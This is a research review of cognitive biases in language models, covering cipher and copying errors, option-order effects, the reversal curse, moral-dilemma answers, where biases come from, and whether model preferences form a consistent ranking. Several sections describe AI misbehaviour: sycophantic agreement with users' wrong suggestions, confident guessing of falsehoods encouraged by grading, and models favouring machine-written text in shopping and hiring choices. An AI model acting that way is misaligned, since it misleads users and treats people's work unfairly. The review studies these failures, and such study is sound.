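Reasoning models can work through a cipher letter by letter, which should reduce their reliance on what sounds likely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) first tested this by repeating some of the experiments on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

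The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with "i". The difference also showed in the length of the reasoning. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

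*CipherBank* (2025) reports that models decoding text with recognisable patterns tended to fit the fragments to plausible language instead of following the cipher's rules. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, 2026) looked for bias when there was no message to decode. They gave three small open models strings of random letters and asked which of 26 shifts had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, so an unbiased model would give each a probability of about 3.8%. They estimated each model's prior by, in effect, averaging its log odds over many strings, with a slight pull towards equal probabilities. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, and each had its own pattern. However, these may be preferences for certain numbers as answers and have little to do with ciphers.

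Leading models of 2026 still failed at an even simpler task with only one correct answer. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. In another test, they repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the exact repetition remained.

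A preference for likely text does not easily explain this, because a more repetitive string is more predictable. Wen and colleagues think the models lose their place. In their account, a model finds the next symbol by looking for an earlier spot where the last few symbols were the same, and a repetitive string has many such spots. They blame the way transformers encode position. When they trained small models with a row and column number for each token, the models could copy strings hundreds of times longer than those in training. People might also lose their place in such a string, but they could use a finger to keep track of it.

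*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests whether models give the usual answer to a question when a different one is right. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Walking is sensible for most short trips, but here the car has to get to the agency. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest on the 100 questions, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 without extended thinking scored 70.7%, compared with 39.7% for the older GPT-4o. Extended thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three percentage points each.

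Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but reports no formal human baseline, and people also make mistakes on questions with a tempting wrong answer. The results for each type of question are imprecise because they seem to rest on 15 answers per model. Tang mentions ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three. With 15 answers, a reported drop of 26.7 points from extended thinking is a difference of four answers.

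None of these 2026 studies repeats the original comparison of likely and unlikely sentences on a leading model. They suggest that related errors persist, but they do not measure how much of the original effect remains.

### The order and labels of options

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested order effects in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In one task, Jev chose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme was listed second, but only 65.6% of the time when it was listed first.

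In a task based on the Linda problem, the order of the options never changed Jev's answer, but the correct option's probability was 93.6% when it came first and 86.5% when it came second. A shift of seven points changes the choice only if the two options are nearly tied, so a test that records only the chosen answers can miss an order effect. The order effect also went in opposite directions in the two tasks, so no single correction for position would remove it from both.

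Imperatrice and colleagues cite other 2026 studies in which rotating the answer options did not change Jev's accuracy on MMLU exam questions, but another decision model, Laya, was highly sensitive to option order. Some specialised models therefore still show order effects, though not on every task.

In most multiple-choice questions, the first option is also labelled "A", so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Researchers can separate the two by changing the letters while keeping the options in place. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) concluded that preferences for particular letters were the main cause of this bias in the models of that time. Suppose a model leans towards "A" by 1.5 to 1 before it considers the content, and the content favours the other option by 55 to 45.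 It will choose "A" about 55% of the time, and swapping the letters will make it prefer the other option. This resembles the cipher errors, because the model's general expectation about the output outweighs weak evidence from the input.

### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that a composer wrote a particular symphony can usually also say who wrote that symphony. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often could not reverse a fact in this way. They fine-tuned models on statements about invented people that gave the name before the description. When given the description and asked for the name, the models did no better than chance.

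GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Celebrities' names are much more common in text than their parents' names, which could explain the gap. The test with invented people rules out that explanation, so it is stronger evidence.

The training objective helps explain this failure, because learning to predict a description after a name does not directly train a model to predict the name after the description. The models could make the reversal when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem is in recalling facts from the weights. People also recall some things better in one direction, such as the alphabet, but they rarely fail so completely with a simple fact.

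A reasoning model might get around the problem by thinking of likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents, and a model with a search tool could look up the answer. Either method would hide the weakness without removing it. The 2023 figures do not measure how often current models fail this way.

### Answering "no" to moral dilemmas

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. Both showed omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting, but it was stronger in the models. Unlike the human participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question.

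Asking about both action and inaction separates omission bias from a bias toward answering "no". For example, a model might answer "no" 80% of the time when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague, and 60% of the time when asked whether she should stay silent. It would then recommend reporting 20% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average of 40% suggests a mild preference for inaction, but the model says "no" 70% of the time on average, and its advice depends mostly on the wording. A study that used only the first question would mistake the model's tendency to say "no" for omission bias.

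In 2026, Li and colleagues found a similar tendency outside moral questions. Qwen3.8-27B often leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation. It did not do this when it wrote its probabilities as numbers, so the tendency may be specific to yes-or-no answers. These tests do not settle whether current models still show the tendency in moral dilemmas.

### Preferring machine-written text

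Models increasingly choose between products, job applications and papers based on text that other models helped to write. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a model, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description about nine times in ten, while a small group of human raters preferred that description only a little over a third of the time.

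The human ratings make it less likely that the machine-written descriptions were simply better, although the small group of raters may not represent customers in general. People also favour their own work and their own group, so the preference has some parallel in human psychology. But a model might favour such text merely because it resembles what the model would write, without recognising its origin. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the preference in today's shopping and hiring agents is uncertain.

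### Human psychology as a guide

McCoy and colleagues argue that researchers should first work out a model's characteristic errors from its training, then ask which of those errors people share. Because many tasks have only one right answer, an accurate model will look human on a test designed for people, and that test may never include the cases where only a model would fail. For example, a rot-13 test that uses ordinary sentences would include few of the unlikely sentences that could expose such failures.

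Famous experiments can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a classic conjunction problem 500 times, and it answered correctly every time, but it was wrong all 500 times on an adapted version with the same logic. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was about 95%. Across 30 such problems, it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of its answers.

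For finding biases that humans lack, psychology's methods are more useful than its list of human errors. One method from cognitive science is to reason from the problem a system has to solve. Ku and colleagues point out that this suits language models well because people define the training objective explicitly. But McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, which gives no obvious reason to expect a model to answer "no" to a moral question whichever way someone asks it. To predict such errors, researchers would also have to examine what post-training rewards.

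## Where the biases come from

A language model's biases have several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model could pick up biases from the people who wrote its training text. It could also acquire them from what developers reward during training, regardless of the text's content, or from later tuning on instructions and human ratings. A measured bias could also be an accident of one training run.

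| Possible cause | What it predicts | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of biased human text | Human errors, more of them where the text contains more | Change the text and keep the objective |
| The training objective and grading | Errors even when the text has none, including errors people don't make | Keep the text and change what training rewards |
| Tuning on instructions or feedback | The same tuning data produces similar biases in different pretrained models | Tune different pretrained models on the same data |
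| Random variation (the null explanation) | Different biases in runs with the same data and settings | Repeat the training with new random seeds |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers cannot separate the four causes by testing only finished chatbots, because any of the causes could produce an effect such as human-like anchoring.

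### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of pretraining and tuning with a method called cross-tuning. The researchers took two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, which consist of example requests with good responses. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which made twelve models.

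Each model received a score for each of 32 biases, based on a comparison of its answers to control and treatment prompts. Thirty of the biases came from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The other two were the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether an argument seems valid. A model's 32 scores make up its bias profile. If instruction data shapes biases most, models tuned on Flan should have similar profiles whichever pretrained model they started from. If pretraining shapes them most, the OLMo-based models should have similar profiles.

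Changing the random seed considerably altered the scores for some biases. With the same data and settings but three different seeds, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A single training run is therefore poor evidence about where any one bias comes from. Averages over three seeds were more reliable, though they correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

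The profiles grouped mainly by pretrained model. Two models' profiles were about 11% closer, on average, if they shared a pretrained model, but only about 4% closer if they shared instruction data. On the silhouette score, where 1 means completely separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. An algorithm that sorted the models without information about their origins also split them almost entirely by pretrained model. The pattern held for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that tuning makes smaller adjustments.

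This is a conclusion about whole profiles, and it does not hold for every bias. The averages for four of them show how much the pattern varies:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

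Framing and belief bias are the only two of the 32 biases on which scores divide completely by pretrained model, with every OLMo-based model scoring above, or below, every T5-based one. Loss aversion scores divide by instruction data instead, with all six models tuned on Tulu-2 scoring higher than all six tuned on Flan. Among 32 biases, one split this clean could easily be luck, but it is a reason not to assume that pretraining explains each individual bias. Status quo bias scores don't group by either pretrained model or instruction data.

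The tuning method may also have made instruction data look less important than it is. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank finetuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias and 0.19 for status quo bias, while the original, fully tuned version scored 0.50 and 0.86. The Llama and Mistral models were fully tuned and grouped similarly, which partly weakens this objection. All of these models are small by current standards, date from 2024 or earlier, and were not trained in long reasoning.

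### Why tuning can still raise bias

The same group had emphasised tuning two years earlier. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models with their tuned versions and found that most of the biases they tested were stronger in the tuned ones.

One test of the certainty effect offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and most people take the $3,000. When the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to prefer the $4,000 gamble. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an agent that maximises expected utility would not switch. A model's score is how much more often it picks the $3,000 option when that option is certain.

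| Model family | Pretrained only | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 (instructions), 0.67 (instructions and feedback) |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A pretrained model can score near zero on a bias test without being rational. In a related test of product choices, the original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that ignores the content of the options cannot show a human bias about them. Tuning teaches the model to answer the question, which may reveal a tendency it already had.

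Mistral provides some evidence for this. The untuned model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's, when the prompt began with a few unrelated example choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. So the two findings are compatible. Pretraining can largely determine which biases a model is prone to, while tuning affects how strongly they show. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples, so tuning may sometimes create a bias rather than just reveal it. Tuning also doesn't always push a model towards human biases. OLMo's score for belief bias on valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

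Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar division for a simpler kind of bias, giving the same answer repeatedly when many would do. They asked Olmo-3-7B for random choices on 4,442 topics, then asked for the same choices in everyday situations. After its first round of tuning, on example conversations, the model named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and almost every time they asked for one to put on an invitation or for a similar use. They call this a deep bias. The same model's bias towards 42 as a random number was shallow, because it mostly disappeared when they asked for, say, a raffle ticket number.

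| Stage of training | Topics with a deep bias | Topics with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Tuning on example conversations | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later tuning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Tuning hardly changed the number of deep biases but multiplied the shallow ones. Of the deepest biases, 62% matched the pretrained model's most likely answer, compared with 21% of the shallowest. If cognitive biases work the same way, a test with a single wording would overstate how much tuning changes a model's lasting tendencies.

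### Human text or the prediction objective

Cross-tuning cannot show which aspect of pretraining produces a bias. OLMo and T5 were pretrained on different text, but they also differ in size and design, and T5 was trained to fill in missing passages, whereas OLMo was trained to predict the next token. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would need to vary it while holding everything else fixed.

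*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines when social stereotypes appear in a model during training. The researchers measured how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence with the opposite description. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. They also counted how often the relevant words occur near each other in the training text. Stereotypes with stronger support in these counts tended to be preferred more strongly by the model. This correlation was absent before training but clear after 2,000 steps.

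They then compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Leaving out Reddit posts reduced gender stereotypes on both of their tests, but racial stereotypes rose on one test and fell on the other. The overall pattern of stereotypes stayed similar across the 25 models, perhaps because most large collections of web text contain the same stereotypes. Across ten random seeds, the overall score on one test varied by 4 percentage points, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.

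Imitation is the most natural explanation of these results, since a stereotype largely consists of words that writers often use together. Framing effects are harder to explain by imitation. A model could learn them from accounts of people who chose differently under different wordings, or because "200 people saved" and "400 people die" usually precede different kinds of text. No one has yet varied the amount of framing-like text in pretraining and measured the result.

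The prediction objective can cause errors even when the training text contains none. In McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments, for example, the model could prefer a likely sentence without any human writer having made that mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.

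Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can at best spread its probability over 365 dates, and any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter one it has never seen. If that share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct.

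The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. If a model puts too much probability on some group of statements, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the excess. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. Teaching models to say this is a task for post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it.

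### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the other guesses, getting on average 10 more right and 30 wrong.

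| Points lost for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Under the usual grading, the guessing model scores higher even though 30 of its answers are false. If a guess has probability p of being right and errors carry a penalty L, the expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

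Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false claims. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so they can favour guessing without intending to. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer some questions.

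Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in a later version of the work titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how each SimpleQA answer would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer.

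This shows that the models guess too much, but not that grading caused it, because the researchers did not train otherwise identical models under different grading rules. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage developers to build models that guess. There is better evidence that rewards during training can change how a model expresses uncertainty, since Sun and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities by rewarding it for their accuracy.

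### Feedback, confidence and agreement

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore caused the loss of calibration, though the tests don't show which part of it was responsible. Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to put all its probability on the most likely answer, and rewarding answers that people like could also make it overconfident.

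To tune a language model on human feedback, developers usually show people pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. This can turn a mild human preference into a strong bias in the model. Suppose people choose the more confident of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the standard formulas, ideal tuning multiplies the language model's odds of giving the confident answer by 1.5^(1/β), where β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. If β is 0.1, odds of 1 to 1 become about 58 to 1.

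The argument depends on people or reward models preferring confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewarding confident responses, whether or not they are correct, as one source of overconfidence. Cho and Koshiyama cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues that links feedback tuning to overconfident answers. But Kalai and colleagues note that feedback also reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

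Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, could arise in the same way if raters slightly prefer answers that share their views. This may explain the GPT-5.6 models that followed users' wrong suggestions in Xiao and Yu's search experiments, but Xiao and Yu did not test the same models before tuning, so their results do not show whether tuning was the cause.

### Optimism before and after tuning

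Cho and Koshiyama also used OptimismBench to measure what they call the alignment effect by comparing eleven pretrained models with their tuned chat versions. Each score is the sum of a model's probabilities of success and failure, minus 100%.

| Model | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
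| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Tuning raised the score in all four Llama models and lowered it in all five Qwen models, so post-training affects this bias, sometimes by a lot, but does not always make a model more consistent. Some of the comparisons are rough because two untuned Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the one Mistral model tested did so only 11% of the time.

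Cho and Koshiyama conclude that each developer's post-training determines the direction of the bias. They suggest that Llama's tuning rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more, but they have not tested this. The families also differ in pretraining, and the cross-tuning results suggest that the same tuning can affect different pretrained models differently. Tuning a Llama model with Qwen's method, and a Qwen model with Llama's, would separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

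Sycophancy probably doesn't cause the optimism. In two tuned models, the score changed by less than 2 points when the scenario was about the user or the user's friend instead of a stranger. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave both success and failure probabilities above 50%, so its high score may come from overestimating the probability of whatever it is asked about.

### Which cause fits which bias

| Bias | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
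|---|---|---|
| Framing, belief bias | Pretraining, whether through its text or its objective | Moderate: direct experiments, but on small, older models |
| Social stereotypes | Imitation of text | Moderate: mostly correlations |
| Preference for likely text, false answers about rare facts | The prediction objective | Strong: theory, supported for likely text by experiments |
| Guessing instead of declining | Grading, on top of errors from pretraining | Moderate: a clear incentive, but no matched training runs |
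| Poor calibration | Post-training | Strong that it contributes, weak on which part |
| Optimistic or pessimistic probabilities | Post-training, possibly interacting with pretraining | Moderate: large shifts with an unknown mechanism |
| Sycophancy | Tuning on feedback | Weak: a plausible mechanism |

The table omits anchoring because the evidence does not favour any cause. In the cross-tuning experiment, T5-based models showed somewhat more anchoring on average than OLMo-based ones, but T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01 with different seeds.

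Itzhak et al. and Yahia et al. both recommend trying to reduce bias during pretraining. That is reasonable where later tuning has little effect, but a bias from pretraining may still respond to later training. When Vo et al. further trained a tuned Olmo model to vary its answers, deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. The deep biases were harder to remove, but reducing them didn't require pretraining a new model.

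## Whether models' preferences form a consistent ranking

A bias such as framing changes a model's answer to one choice. A model's answers across many choices may also be inconsistent with each other. If its choices are complete and transitive, they put the options in a single ranking. An agent whose choices fit no ranking might lose money by trading on them, and it would be hard to say what the agent prefers.

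### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a consistent ranking of preferences in 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They always used both orders, and in most experiments they asked every question ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few questions.

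Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one question to the next along a bell curve, with average μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose receiving a car has an average utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and receiving a horse has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The difference is 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the car 73% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match all the recorded choices, and the researchers then check whether these predict choices left out of the fit.

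More capable models were more decisive, and their choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Answering by coin flip would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three comparisons are cycles.

The researchers also tested whether models value a gamble at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average departure from this rule was smaller in more capable models, even when a prompt described an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, without stating probabilities. Models could have failed this test, because the distances between utilities were estimated from how often the model chose each outcome, and those distances need not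 predict how it values gambles.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent with scale. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the basic fit by repeating the procedure with seven newer models and four narrower sets of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

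A good fit is fairly easy to achieve, because many of the 500 outcomes are so different that almost any sensible ranking would separate them. Held-out accuracy also measures only whether the fit predicts which option a model picks more often, not how often the model picks it. Part of the improvement with scale may come from small models reading the options poorly. For example, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent once the researchers average over both orders of the options.

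Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between lives in different countries by asking models about different numbers of lives and fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. An exchange rate this extreme can come from fairly mild preferences. Suppose a is 0.3 for both countries, b is 0.7 higher for Japan, and the difference in utility has a standard deviation of 1. If offered equal numbers of lives, the model would choose the Japanese ones 76% of the time, which is still a bias, but the exchange rate would be e^(0.7/0.3), or about ten to one.

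### One noisy ranking or several

If a model's choices come from one ranking plus noise, their frequencies should follow a pattern. Suppose the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then C is further below A than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices:

P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

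This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. It holds whenever the noise is independent and equally large for every item.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the condition on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair in four sets of 50 items. In one set they chose the funnier joke, and in another the person a runaway car should hit. In the other two, which had correct answers, they chose the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. For every three items in a set, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the condition. They compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets, where each choice depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates.

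The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it remained larger when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

These results rule out a single ranking with equal noise. They do not by themselves rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 1, 0 and −0.5, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then predicts that A beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 69% of the time, even though C ranks below B. However, unequal spreads cannot explain the case of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in this model the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

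A model that switches between several consistent rankings can produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, it might compare job offers by pay, hours or location, picking one of the three at random for each question.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay: A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Hours: B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Location: C, A, B | A | C | C |
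| Overall | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

Every answer follows a consistent ranking, but the totals form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, αₖ is how often it answers at random when using that ranking, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking. The effective number of rankings summarises the weights πₖ. It is 2 for two equally common rankings and 1.4 if one of the two has 90% of the weight.

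| Model | Rankings, moral dilemmas | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas | Rankings, cities | Excess shortfall, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

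The shortfalls are in percentage points beyond what the simulations produced. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas was unreliable. For comparison, human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.6 rankings.

The mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas and still had a larger excess shortfall than GPT-OSS 20B, which needed almost four. Unequal noise or comparing different pairs on different features could account for some of this.

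Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. City populations are facts, but most of the models still needed more than one ranking for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and refer to plural values only for the jokes and moral dilemmas. The fitting method cannot distinguish confusion from plural values, so a mixed result on moral questions could also be partly confusion.

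A model can violate strong transitivity and still produce very few cycles. Suppose it picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 70%. Its majority choices still give the order A, B, C, but strong transitivity would require it to pick A over C at least 90% of the time. If each question were asked once, the three answers would form a cycle about 23% of the time. If one in thirty sets of three were like this, and the model's answers to all the others never varied, fewer than 1% of sampled sets would be cycles. Close comparisons are probably much more common among 50 jokes or 50 pedestrians than among outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids. Mazeika and colleagues also found cycle rates under 1% only in the largest models they tested, while Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones.

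### Economic content and presentation

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated how models respond to the content of a choice from how they respond to its presentation. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answered with a single token without reasoning first. Whenever one portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve preferred it. All were also averse to risk, to degrees that varied almost fourfold. Most models' rankings were nearly transitive after the researchers averaged over both orders of presenting the portfolios.

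To test presentation, they offered two identical portfolios, or added a third that was worse than both. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Transitive choices | Identical options treated alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
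| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A score of 0 for identical options means the model always chose the same label. This is harmless if the portfolios are identical, but the label could determine the choice between two nearly equal ones.

The scores in the last column make decisive models look worse. If adding a third option triples the odds of choosing one original option over the other, or cuts them to a third, the score is 0.5. If it moved the odds from 50:1 to 800:1, the score would be only 0.12, although the model would still almost always choose the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster find that the ranking is stable but the strength of preference is not, and that this instability matters mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

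### Indifference or no preference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a preference for one label as a way of expressing indifference when a prompt doesn't allow "neither". When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A in both orders. It consistently took the money when they raised the offer to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which counts "always A" as an even split, also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

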